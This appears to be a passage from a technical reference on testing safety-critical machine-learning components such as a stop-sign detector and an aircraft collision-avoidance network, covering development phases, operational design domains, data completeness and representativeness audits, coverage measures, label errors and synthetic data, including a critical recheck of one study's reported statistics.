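# Testing machine-learning components across development phases: data completeness, robustness of inference and the choice of tests

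## The component, its development phases and the properties to be tested

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. For example, a component may find road signs in a self-driving car's camera images or advise an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers build such components in phases. They gather data, train a model, verify it, and install it in the system where it will run. Each phase produces something different to test, and a test supports claims only about what it examined. Checking the collected photographs does not measure the finished detector's error rate, and a detector with a low error rate on a workstation may make more errors on the small computer in the car.

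Developers usually train a component by supervised learning. They collect examples, each pairing an input *x* with the corresponding output *y*, and assume that an unknown function *f* links the two. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of a model *h* until *h(x)* is close to *y* on those examples. The goal is for the model to generalise, meaning that *h* is also close to *f* on inputs that nobody collected. This is difficult for images. One high-definition video frame holds more than six million colour values, so even an enormous collection of photographs samples only a tiny part of what a camera could record.

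### Two examples

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector to illustrate AMLAS, a process for building a machine-learning component's safety argument alongside the component. The detector is a worked example on paper and has not been tested on the road, but its requirements are explicit enough to reason with. It takes frames from a camera and draws a labelled box round each object it finds. A separate decision component combines the results from many frames before the car brakes.

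The main safety requirement is that the detector identify any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres. The probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none must stay below 1% in each frame, and the reported position must lie within 1.2 metres of the true one. Engineers derive such figures from the performance required of the whole vehicle. They might start with the number of signs per 1,000 miles that a careful and competent human driver would miss, then work back from it using the number of signs on the route, the frame rate and the stopping distance in bad conditions.

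The figures make sense only together with the decision component. At thirty frames a second, a detector exactly at the 1% limit would report about eighteen non-existent stop signs a minute, which is tolerable only if a later stage discards isolated detections. A detector could also miss one sign in twenty completely and still reach the required 95% if testers pool the frames from all signs, but not if they apply the figure to each sign separately. The wording ("any stop sign") suggests the stricter reading, but a test report has to state which one the testers used.

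Developers of object detectors mostly work with a different number, mean average precision. This is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. Paterson and colleagues therefore translate the three safety requirements into one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and add that the score must hold across these conditions:

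| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

These conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which may never occur on a real road. The conditions apply to the score of 0.90. They are relevant to the 95% of frames only if a detector scoring 0.90 also meets the original safety requirements, which needs separate evidence because the definition of mean average precision does not guarantee it.

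The other example comes from ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses two simplified versions: HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories, and VCAS, which gives vertical ones. In each, a neural network takes a few numbers describing the encounter between two aircraft and returns an advisory. Engineers can name every input, state its range and lay a grid over the whole input space. Nobody can do this for the detector's six million pixel values in a way that corresponds to rain or a bent sign. Methods that depend on covering the input space, or on reasoning about all of it, therefore work much better on the collision-avoidance network, and success there is weak evidence that they would work on the detector.

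### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A conventional test checks a program against a specification detailed enough for programmers to write the code from it. No such specification exists for a stop-sign detector, because nobody can define a stop sign in pixel values. The 95% figure sets how often the detector must be right, but it does not define the right answer for any particular image. Examples take the place of the missing rules, so *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021), a survey of methods for producing safety evidence, treats the data as an encoding of the requirements. An omitted kind of weather or a wrong label is therefore a fault in the specification, and inspecting the code will not reveal it.

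Testers also need a test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2026) gives the standard account of the oracle problem, in which the oracle is absent or unreliable, typically because no one readily knows the correct output. An accountant can work out what a payroll program should print, but the detector's oracle is usually a person who drew a box round the sign beforehand. This takes labour, restricts testing to labelled images and introduces human error. Sometimes there is no settled answer. Ashmore and colleagues ask, for example, whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. In collision avoidance, experts may disagree about the best advisory at a given instant, but a simulator can run the encounter forward and show whether the aircraft came too close.

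Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem because the tester needs no correct answer, only a relation that should hold between two outputs. For example, adding light fog to a photograph should leave the detected sign unchanged, so a changed output exposes a fault even if nobody labelled the photograph. However, a detector that misses the sign in both versions also passes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) raises a different objection, that the technique increases the number of possible test cases without accounting for the component's statistical nature.

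Because of this statistical nature, one failed test does not necessarily indicate a bug, as the literature review *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) also notes. A detector with a 95% requirement can fail on five frames in a hundred and still meet it. Passing is not conclusive either, because testers see only a finite sample. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, calls an acceptance procedure sound at level δ if the probability of accepting an unacceptable system is at most δ. Alenezi also expresses the system's behaviour as a function of its code, data, input feature definitions, trained parameters and runtime environment. Retraining on new data changes the behaviour even if the code stays the same, so the old test results apply only to the earlier version.

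Code coverage loses most of its value when the component is a neural network. In conventional software, testers count the statements or branches their tests have executed as a rough measure of how much behaviour they have exercised. A neural network runs the same short piece of code for every input, and a good network differs from a useless one in its parameters. High branch coverage of that code therefore gives little or no information about the trained network, as Ashmore and colleagues point out. Researchers have proposed measures based on the network's structure instead, but experiments are needed to determine whether tests that score higher on these measures find more faults.

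### The four phases

Ashmore and colleagues divide development into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. In their account, developers return to an earlier phase whenever a result is inadequate.

Data management starts from the requirements and ends with data sets. The team collects samples, standardises and labels them, adds synthetic variants where real samples are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and analyses the result. Paterson and colleagues keep three sets apart. The developers train and tune on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data; the verification data stay out of their hands and serve only to check the finished model. (Machine-learning developers call the portion used for tuning "validation data". Software engineers mean something else by validation, an independent check that a system meets its users' needs.)

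No model exists yet, so every test at this point is a test of data. In the stop-sign example, the checks show that the images, which come from Germany, include signs that British roads do not have. They also show too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife and not enough heavy rain. The team removes the foreign signs, merges the wildlife signs into one class and adds synthetic images of rain. Someone must then show that the synthetic rain resembles real rain closely enough, which Ashmore and colleagues list among the open problems.

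In model learning, the team chooses a type of model, a measure of error to minimise and the settings of the training procedure, and then trains. Because training involves chance, repeated runs produce a pool of different candidate models. The team can now measure performance for the first time, using the internal test data. In the stop-sign example, several candidates meet the requirements, and the team picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Its score on those data is probably a little too high, because the team chose it for that score. The phase produces the trained model.

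In model verification, testers, preferably independent ones, run the trained model on the verification data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this a condition of deployment. The team may also attempt formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the model has a stated property. If the model lacks the property, the attempt typically produces a counterexample.

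Views differ on what verification data should contain. Paterson and colleagues hold that the data need not be balanced or complete, and they deliberately include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Stefani and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover all the intended operating conditions with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The two policies suit different claims. A set full of hard cases is good at exposing failures, but its error rate does not estimate the error rate on the road, where thick fog is rare. A sample that reflects how often each condition occurs on the road gives that estimate, but it may contain almost no thick fog. A team that wants to make both claims needs both sets, or a record of how to reweight one into the other.

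Deployment begins when engineers convert the trained model to fit the target platform. EASA's *Concept Paper*, 2024 guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation, calls the result the inference model. In the stop-sign example, the developers train with the software library TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's parameters at lower numerical precision. The inference model is therefore a slightly different function from the trained model and may classify an input near the boundary between "stop sign" and "no stop sign" differently. Test results and proofs from the verification phase apply only to the trained model until somebody shows that they also hold for the inference model. For this reason, Paterson and colleagues have the team rerun the verification on the deployment hardware.

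Once the system is in use, engineers can monitor whether the inputs still match their assumptions and whether the component still meets its requirements. The inputs are now real but have no labels, so the oracle problem is hardest in this phase. For example, nobody has drawn boxes on the frames that a car recorded this morning.

### Properties of the data

Judging whether data cover "all relevant conditions" requires a list of those conditions. That list is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system or component should work. EASA's definition includes the range of each operating parameter, its distribution and the dependencies between parameters. The six rows of the stop-sign table and the restriction to British roads are parts of such a domain. Ashmore and colleagues place a fly on the camera lens in the operational domain, but a cracked lens in the failure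 domain, which covers inputs that arrive when something else in the system has broken. They define a separate adversarial domain for inputs that an attacker might craft. Data can be thorough for one of these domains and useless for the others. Tests based on the ODD also miss any condition left out of it, such as snow, which does not appear in the stop-sign table.

Relevance means that the data fit the task and the setting; data on German signs would not be relevant to a car for British roads. Accuracy means that measurements and labels are correct. For the detector, one data requirement is that each box contain the entire stop sign, including any hidden parts. Balance concerns only the number of samples in each class. In the stop-sign example, the data set must contain equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, even though drivers see some signs far more often than others.

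Usage diverges over completeness. Ashmore and colleagues call a data set complete if it contains suitable distributions and combinations of features, which puts proportions and coverage under one word. Paterson and colleagues ask whether the identified features are present for all classes, and for the detector they demand samples of each viable combination in the table. EASA counts a data set as complete if it covers the entire ODD sufficiently, where the applicant's own data requirements define "sufficiently", and uses representativeness separately for a distribution similar to that of the actual inputs. (These definitions may still move: EASA (2026) mentions a proposed third issue of the guidance.)

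This reference treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties. Completeness means that the data contain samples of every relevant condition and combination of conditions in the ODD. Representativeness means that the data contain those conditions in the proportions expected in use. Four well-chosen photographs could show every level of every row in the stop-sign table, but covering every combination takes up to 1,728. A set with exactly one photograph of each combination would be complete but far from representative, since a quarter of its images would show high rain. A year of ordinary driving might produce a set that is representative but incomplete, with no severely damaged sign in dense fog.

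### Properties of the model

Performance is how well the model does on a stated measure, such as the share of frames with a correct detection. The choice of measure matters as much as the value. Ashmore and colleagues warn that simple overall scores are easy to produce, and that developers report them too often without explaining their relevance to the operating domain. For example, an average score across all weather conditions can hide very poor performance in one of them.

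"Robust" has at least three meanings in the sources. Ashmore and colleagues call a model robust if it performs well when inputs in use differ from those in training, for example because a road is flooded or a sensor has failed. EASA calls a system robust if it maintains its performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the component, EASA distinguishes generalisation from robustness in adverse conditions, which include rare cases, attacks and inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists robustness among the properties of a data set.

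In this reference, a component is robust if it still meets its requirement when its inputs change within a stated range. Testers can check the claim that a component "keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to medium fog", whereas "robust to fog" is incomplete because it gives neither the requirement nor the range. Local robustness concerns a single input and means that the output stays acceptable for every input within a fixed distance of that one.

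EASA's *stability* of a model is a close relative. For inputs *x* and *x′* and positive numbers δ and ε, it requires that

‖*x′* − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε,

where *f* now stands for the model: a small change of input may cause only a small change of output. The condition compares outputs with each other and never with the truth, so a detector that misses a certain sign in every slightly altered version of a photograph is perfectly stable there. It is not locally robust, because a missed sign is not an acceptable output. The word "distance" hides a further difficulty. A small numerical change to every pixel and a light mist may look equally harmless to a driver and lie at very different distances from the original image.

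### What a safety case needs from a test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim ("the detector meets its safety requirements on these roads") into narrower ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence, and it lists the assumptions behind each step.

In the safety argument that Paterson and colleagues lay out, a passed test is only one piece of the support needed. The safety case also needs evidence that the verification was independent of development, that the test data suffice to check the intent of the requirement in the operating context, and that the test platform is close enough to the operational one. Suppose testers report a mean average precision of 0.93 for the stop-sign detector. If the developers had tuned the model on the same images, the figure would be weak evidence of its performance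 on new ones. If the images contained no fog, the fog requirement would remain untested, and if the tests ran on the trained model in a data centre, so would the inference model in the car. A proof similarly needs an argument that the proved property expresses what the requirement intended, and that the mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings.

Ashmore and colleagues add that evidence should be relevant to the context of use. For a car, they note, robustness to changes in image contrast matters less than robustness to changes in weather. For the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues include an illustrative plot in which the detector's score drops below 0.90 once a simulated fog parameter passes 0.5. This result supports a safety claim only if a value of 0.5 represents thicker fog than any the car will normally drive in. Establishing that requires measurements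 of real fog, which tests of the network cannot provide.

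## Audits of data sets: completeness and representativeness

An audit of a data set examines the samples and their labels without running any model, so a team can begin one while it is still collecting photographs. Auditors mostly check completeness, which is whether every relevant condition and combination appears, and representativeness, which is whether they appear in the proportions expected in use. For images, neither check is feasible at the level of pixel values. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asks whether developers could measure completeness in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space". The ODD makes something like this possible because people can list and count levels of rain, fog and damage.

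### Counting combinations

The team lists the conditions and divides each one into levels, or into bins if the condition is a number such as altitude. It then tags every sample with its levels, counts the samples in each combination of levels and looks for combinations with none. For the stop-sign detector, the table of conditions already lists the conditions and their levels, which form 1,728 combinations to fill.

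Tagging takes most of the labour. A camera's clock and a weather record can supply some tags, but a person has to judge whether a sign is half hidden. Two people will also disagree about where medium rain becomes high rain unless the team defines the boundary, for example in millimetres per hour. A wrong tag can make a combination of conditions appear covered when the data set contains no examples of it.

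Some combinations may be impossible, but a team can also delete possible ones by mistake. Oncoming headlights cause glare in the dark, so a team that assumes glare comes only from the sun would wrongly rule out the three glare angles in the dark. This would remove 432 combinations, leaving 1,296, and the team would never look for photographs of the deleted ones. Each deletion needs a recorded reason, because it can raise the coverage score without adding any images.

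Even 1,296 photographs of specified conditions would be expensive to collect. Pairwise coverage, a measure borrowed from combinatorial software testing, is much cheaper. It requires only that every pair of levels from two different conditions occur together in at least one sample. Among the fifteen ways to choose two of the six conditions, three combine two four-level conditions, nine combine a four-level with a three-level condition, and three combine two three-level conditions. The number of pairs of levels is therefore

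3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183.

One photograph shows 15 of these pairs. The set still needs at least 16 photographs, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs of levels and each photograph shows only one of them.

A pairwise set needs fewer photographs because it doesn't have to cover combinations of three conditions. Suppose the detector misses a half-hidden sign in dense fog at night but detects signs when only two of those conditions are present. A pairwise set can include a half-hidden sign in fog, a half-hidden sign at night and a clear sign in fog at night without including all three conditions together. The table has 847 triples of levels, and one photograph shows 20 of them, so 16 photographs cover at most 320, or 38%.

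Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, point out that a single data point can satisfy coverage measures of this sort, even for a critical scenario. They suggest also checking each scenario's share of the samples. Statistically, estimating an error rate for each combination takes many more samples. Full coverage can also require absurd additions, such as Sahu and Carlan's example of a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. Someone then has to decide whether to include the scene, given how likely it is and how hard it would be to obtain.

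### Coverage when the inputs are numbers

Stefani and colleagues read EASA's guidance as anticipating pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters. Their companion paper on completeness, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), is stricter and requires at least one sample in every admissible combination of bins. The auditor first merges closely related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and works out how the remaining ones depend on each other. The auditor then removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, chooses the bins, with narrower ones where a small change matters more, and counts the samples.

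Stefani and colleagues tried this on VCAS, the simplified system that gives vertical collision-avoidance advisories. Its five inputs are the relative altitude of the other aircraft (100 bins), the vertical rates of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time to the closest point of approach (60 bins) and the previous advisory (nine values), which give 55,296,000 combinations. The simulated intruder always flew level, so they reduced its vertical rate to a single bin. They also reduced the previous advisory to one bin, on the grounds that it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 192,000 combinations.

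Physics removed more. Two aircraft can come dangerously close only if they can close the altitude gap in the time left. With a threshold of 100 feet for a near mid-air collision and a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest relative altitude that still matters with time τ remaining is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ).

Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, the limit is about 633 feet, and more than roughly 26 seconds before it, the whole range of 1,500 feet matters. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

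The data came from earlier simulations not designed for coverage. Their 1.97 million rows filled 6,455 (3.36%) of the 192,000 combinations, and 2,001 (2.62%) of the 76,416 that remained after the physical argument had removed the others. More than two thirds of the filled combinations were therefore among those removed. The list of 74,415 empty combinations is useful because engineers can convert them back into altitudes, rates and times and run them as new scenarios.

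The deletions are more questionable than the low score. The reduction from 55 million to 192,000 combinations was much larger than the one made on physical grounds, and it came from two decisions about what to count. The intruder's stated vertical rate ranges from −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute, yet the data contain only level flight. An audit of the full table would show 31 of the 32 vertical-rate bins empty, but the reduced audit omits them and could eventually report 100%. That result would support claims only about encounters with intruders in level flight. The previous advisory is also an input to the system, so the same geometry can lead to different advice. Encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart are harmless only if the system does not intervene. A faulty network could order a climb that brings the aircraft back together, and the audit no longer requires a test of such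 encounters.

An auditor might also want to delete combinations because they are improbable. Doing so requires a probabilistic model of the ODD and, as Stefani and colleagues note, the certification authority's consent.

Even full coverage would show only that the tests had reached each bin. The same paper uses a model from software engineering in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, this puts the program into a wrong state, and that state reaches the output. Filling a bin meets at most the first of these conditions.

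### Geometric and density-based measures

Binning treats two samples on either side of a boundary as different, even if they are close together, and two at opposite ends of one bin as the same. Other measures use the distances between samples. Both papers by Stefani and colleagues draw on a 2024 comparison by Hirschle and colleagues, which includes the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the samples. Coverage is the hull's share of the ODD's volume. This measure is easy to picture, but eight encounters at the corners of a three-parameter ODD would score 100% with nothing in the middle. New samples inside the hull do not raise the score, and the calculation becomes impractical as parameters are added.

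Alternatively, one can draw a ball of fixed radius around each sample and measure the volume the balls fill. Samples in the interior now count, but the score depends heavily on the radius. It can also exceed 1, which may happen when the calculation counts overlaps twice or includes the parts of balls that lie outside the ODD.

Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each sample and adds up the bumps to estimate the density of data at every point. Regions of low density are the gaps. In their comparison, this method scaled better and could show where coverage was thin. Someone still has to choose the bump width, and all three measures need a common scale for unlike quantities, which means deciding, for example, whether 100 feet of altitude is as large a difference as two seconds of warning time. An engineer can defend such a choice for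 the collision-avoidance network, but "minor damage" and "30° glare" have no natural distance between them, so counting combinations suits the stop-sign table better.

### Measuring proportions

Checking representativeness requires a target distribution, which gives the share of samples expected in each bin. Suppose a team expects rain in 25% of the frames its cars will record, but only 10% of its photographs show rain. Let *p*ᵢ be the target share of bin *i*, *q*ᵢ the observed share, *n* the number of samples and *k* the number of bins. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

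χ² = Σ (*nq*ᵢ − *np*ᵢ)² / (*np*ᵢ).

The test rejects the target if χ² exceeds a critical value that depends on *k* − 1, the number of degrees of freedom. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares directly:

D = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows fastest where the target expects data and the set has almost none. Cramér's V, in the version that Stefani and colleagues define for this comparison, removes the sample size from chi-squared:

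V = √(χ² / *n*).

In the rain example, D is about 0.09 and V about 0.35 regardless of the number of photographs, but chi-squared grows with that number. With 20 photographs, two of them rainy, chi-squared is 2.4, which is below the critical value of 3.84 at the usual 5% significance level, so the data pass. With 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, it is 120, and the data fail. A small data set can therefore pass despite a serious mismatch, while a very large data set fails even when the mismatch is trivial.

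EASA and Collins Aerospace tried such tests in a joint project on a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* lists data quality among the things they assessed. According to Stefani and colleagues, the partners compared the durations of flight regimes with bell-shaped target distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. The test could reject data that looked like a good match, and its result changed with the significance level. Small or empty expected counts made it less reliable. To assess completeness, the partners divided the ODD into subspaces and checked that each held enough examples. Stefani and colleagues object that the partners demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

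EASA presents its concept paper as a first set of objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper sets no threshold for representativeness, and the research project behind EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* was asked to recommend methods. For now, applicants must choose the measure, target and pass mark themselves and defend their choices.

### The German Aerospace Center study

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a study that makes all three choices explicit. They compared 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters with a target distribution for each input of VCAS and its horizontal counterpart HCAS. Their procedure takes the target from real operational data if these exist, and otherwise from representative simulations, a physical argument or expert judgement, in that order of preference. For the demonstration they relied on expert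 judgement and engineering assumptions, and assumed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical rate, and a uniform one for every other input.

They also set the thresholds themselves. A divergence below 0.05 counts as "excellent", below 0.15 as "good", below 0.30 as "moderate" and below 0.50 as "poor", and anything higher fails. The corresponding limits for V are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A parameter passes overall if every bin contains at least one sample and both measures are within tolerance, for example "good" or better.

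The chi-squared test was useless as a pass/fail criterion. The study applied it to VCAS's time to the closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform because the simulator had recorded encounters at a steady rate. The test still rejected uniformity at every number of bins tried. Stefani and colleagues blame the sample size, and the rain example shows why they are right. The test also assumes independent samples, but successive rows from one simulated encounter are far from independent, so the 1.97 million rows contain much less information than 1.97 million separate encounters would.

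Relative altitude is the clearest example of why filling bins is not enough to make data representative. The data filled 89.65% of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04, a clear fail. Most rows lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the target distribution was spread over 2,800 feet either way. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate near small relative altitudes, so it may be the broad target that needs correcting. The fail means that the data differ from an assumed distribution, and only records of real traffic could show which is closer to reality.

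The study's values of V need a separate check. When the observed shares *q*ᵢ are close to the target shares *p*ᵢ, χ²/*n* is about twice the divergence D, so V should be close to √(2D). (If *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(1 + *e*ᵢ) with small *e*ᵢ, χ²/*n* is exactly Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ² and the divergence is about half that sum.) For HCAS's range to the intruder, the divergence is 0.0236, which gives a V of about 0.22, but the study reports 0.0212, about a tenth of that.

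With 100 bins, dividing χ² by *n*(*k* − 1) instead of *n* would make V smaller by a factor of about ten, since √99 is 9.95. The paper's discussion also describes V as normalised by sample size and degrees of freedom, which matches this calculation but not the paper's earlier equation. The rejected time parameter, with a reported V of 0.0013, is further evidence. If that V were √(χ²/*n*), χ² could be no more than about 3.3 even with all 1.97 million rows. This is far below the critical value of about 123 for 100 bins, so the test would have accepted the match.

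Multiplying the reported values by √99 undoes the extra division:

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | V as reported | V by the stated equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good | 1.67, fail |
| VCAS own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate | 2.35, fail |
| VCAS time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent | 0.01, excellent |
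| HCAS range to intruder | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent | 0.21, moderate |
| HCAS bearing angle | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate | 2.77, fail |
| HCAS relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail | 5.54, fail |
| HCAS intruder speed | 100% | 0.0444, excellent | 0.0202, excellent | unclear |
| HCAS time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019, excellent | 0.0060, excellent | 0.06, excellent |

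Intruder speed, for which the study used 20 bins, fits neither version. Its divergence suggests a V near 0.30, but undoing a division by √19 gives only 0.09. The percentages of filled bins are also puzzling, because 100 bins can only yield whole percentages. Resolving either problem would require the original data.

The normalisation changes the overall result for range to the intruder. All its bins contain data, and it passes easily with the reported V. The stated equation gives only a "moderate" V, so the parameter no longer meets a tolerance of "good" or better. The normalisation also affects the study's account of the other parameters. Stefani and colleagues explain the milder V ratings for altitude, vertical rate and bearing by saying that empty bins inflate the divergence. They replace each empty bin's share with one in a million to keep the divergence finite, so with 100 equally likely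 bins each empty one adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or about 0.09. Bearing has roughly one empty bin and a divergence of 1.12, so its mismatch must come almost entirely from bins that contain data. V calculated by the stated equation also indicates a large mismatch.

Dividing by *k* − 1 is a legitimate way to keep V between 0 and 1 when all bins are equally likely, but the thresholds then have to change too. The study took its thresholds from conventions for the undivided quantity, and these are very lenient when applied to the divided V with 100 bins. If nearly all the data lay in half of 100 equally likely bins, with a single row in each of the others, V would be 1.0 by the stated equation but about 0.10 after the division, which would count as "good".

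But the undivided V does not fit the study's scale for the divergence either. A V below 0.20 corresponds to a divergence below about 0.02, so a parameter can be "excellent" on one scale and "moderate" on the other even when the two measures are consistent. The rain example is "good" by divergence and "poor" by V. A team that adopts both measures should work out how much mismatch each threshold permits before looking at its data.

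Parameter-by-parameter tests also miss how the conditions combine. Half of a set of photographs might show rain and half might show darkness, exactly as intended, while all the rain falls at night. In the completeness paper, the combinations of three VCAS inputs were only 3.36% full, although each input on its own looks well covered by comparison in the table above. (The two papers use somewhat different ranges and bins.)

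Stefani and colleagues arrange the two audits in a loop. The team checks representativeness first, then completeness, and starts again whenever it adds data. In a data set with nearly two million rows, adding one sample for each empty combination hardly changes the proportions. But a team that adds several hundred photographs of rare combinations to a set of 3,000 makes the set more complete and less representative, which is another reason to keep a separate set for each purpose.

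### Errors in the labels

A test set can have the right conditions in the right proportions and still contain wrong labels. A program can easily find some errors, such as a bounding box that extends beyond the image or a class that does not exist. Finding a label that is plausible but wrong requires a person or a second source of information.

The damage depends on whether the labels and the model fail on the same samples. Take a simplified task in which the model only decides whether a frame contains a stop sign. If it is wrong on a share *r* of frames, the labels are wrong on a share *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

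*r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e*.

With 3% for each, this is 5.8%. A model that is right 97% of the time then appears to be right 94.2% of the time, so it appears to fail a 95% requirement although it meets it.

Errors that coincide have the opposite effect and are worse for safety, because they make the detector look better than it is. If annotators overlook 30 of 1,000 signs because branches hide them, and the detector misses the same 30 and another 30, it finds 94% of all the signs but scores 96.9% on the labelled ones (940 of 970). This is a realistic worry because annotators and detectors plausibly have trouble with the same small, dark or half-hidden signs.

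To audit the labels, a team can have a second group of annotators label a random sample without seeing the first group's labels, and then report the disagreements separately for each condition. Rechecking only the samples where a trained model's output differs from the label takes less work. It would catch many independent errors but none of the 30 hidden signs, because neither the label nor the model's output shows a sign there. It also tends to raise the model's score, since nobody looks for cases where both are wrong.

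Labels can appear contradictory even when they are all correct. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) discusses a fictional drone that must recognise its own landing from accelerations, airspeed and a laser measurement of height. A very smooth landing in wet conditions may produce little acceleration, and stray reflections may make the laser report a high altitude. The readings then look like ordinary flight, although the correct label is "landing". Relabelling would not help. The drone may need another sensor, and in this case the data audit has exposed a fault in the system's design.

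### Filling gaps with synthetic samples

Gaps in the collision-avoidance network's data are fairly simple to fill. A simulated encounter gives the network a few numbers in the same form as a real one, and the remaining doubt is whether aircraft fly that way. An artificial photograph must also match real ones in features that affect the detector, some of which people may not notice.

Generated images are still attractive because real data can be hard to collect. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel note that collecting it for automated vehicles takes time, depends on chance and can be dangerous in the situations that matter for safety. They propose to start from the requirements, find the coverage gaps and generate images to fill them. Dola and colleagues look for unusual inputs without a list of conditions. They use a generative model, which produces images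 from a short list of numbers, and apply combinatorial coverage to those numbers, with constraints that favour rare images. In their experiments, the resulting tests were more diverse than those of existing methods and better at targeting rare inputs that reveal faults. But the numbers are not labelled with conditions such as "fog" or "damage", so covering them fully does not fill any particular row of the stop-sign table.

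A generator is also limited by its own data. Banks and Ashmore warn that a small set of recorded landings is likely to contain unintended bias, and that a generative model can amplify it. If every recorded landing took place on dry grass, the model may generate ten thousand more without adding any other surface.

Sahu and Carlan tried gap filling on a stop-sign recogniser with a German collection of traffic-sign images. Snow was missing from the labelled conditions, so they added artificial snow to the images. The share of stop signs that the recogniser missed rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. They treat the rise as evidence that the new images expose a weakness. That may well be right, but the rise could also come partly from the way the snow was drawn. Even a modest number of real photographs of signs in snow would help to separate the two explanations. If the recogniser missed a similar share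 of signs in real snow, the artificial images would be much better evidence. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data can replace collected data.

Until somebody has made that comparison, the audit should count real and synthetic samples separately. A combination filled only by synthetic images is still a gap in the real data. The team can also leave that combination empty and narrow the ODD. Banks and Ashmore suggest restricting where the drone may operate until more data are available, which makes it somewhat less useful but avoids relying on the generator.

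### Conditions that nobody listed

An audit measures coverage only of the conditions someone has listed, so a high score can be misleading. In their other experiment, Sahu and Carlan used a model that marks railway tracks in pictures from the front of a train, and checked whether the images covered all pairs of their chosen labels. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs, or more than 99%, but the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no label for fog.

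When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to all the test images, the model's mean intersection over union fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. This score is the area on which the model and the correct answer agree, divided by the total area that either marks, averaged over the classes. The doubt about the artificial snow applies here too, but the coverage figure would have been the same if the score had fallen twice as far. Adding a fog label would have lowered the coverage figure, because there were no images to pair fog with the other labels.

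The list therefore needs its own review by people who know the roads, the railway or the airspace. CV-HAZOP, a method that Sahu and Carlan describe, makes the search for hazards more systematic. It combines each parameter of a vision system with guide words such as "more". For example, combining "light source intensity" with "more" leads to the hazard of overexposed objects. Banks and Ashmore extend the search to faulty equipment. For the drone with four inputs, they think it reasonable to require data in which one sensor fails, such as a height reading of 100 feet while the other inputs indicate a landing, but unreasonable to require three simultaneous failures. Both approaches lengthen the list, but someone still has to think of the parameter or the failure.

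## Statistical theory: how many tests a claim needs

A data audit can confirm that the test set contains a photograph of a damaged sign in dense fog at night, but one photograph is almost no evidence of how often the detector misses signs in those conditions. To make a claim about the miss rate, the team needs enough photographs of each kind. Statistical theory gives the number needed if the tests meet some demanding assumptions.

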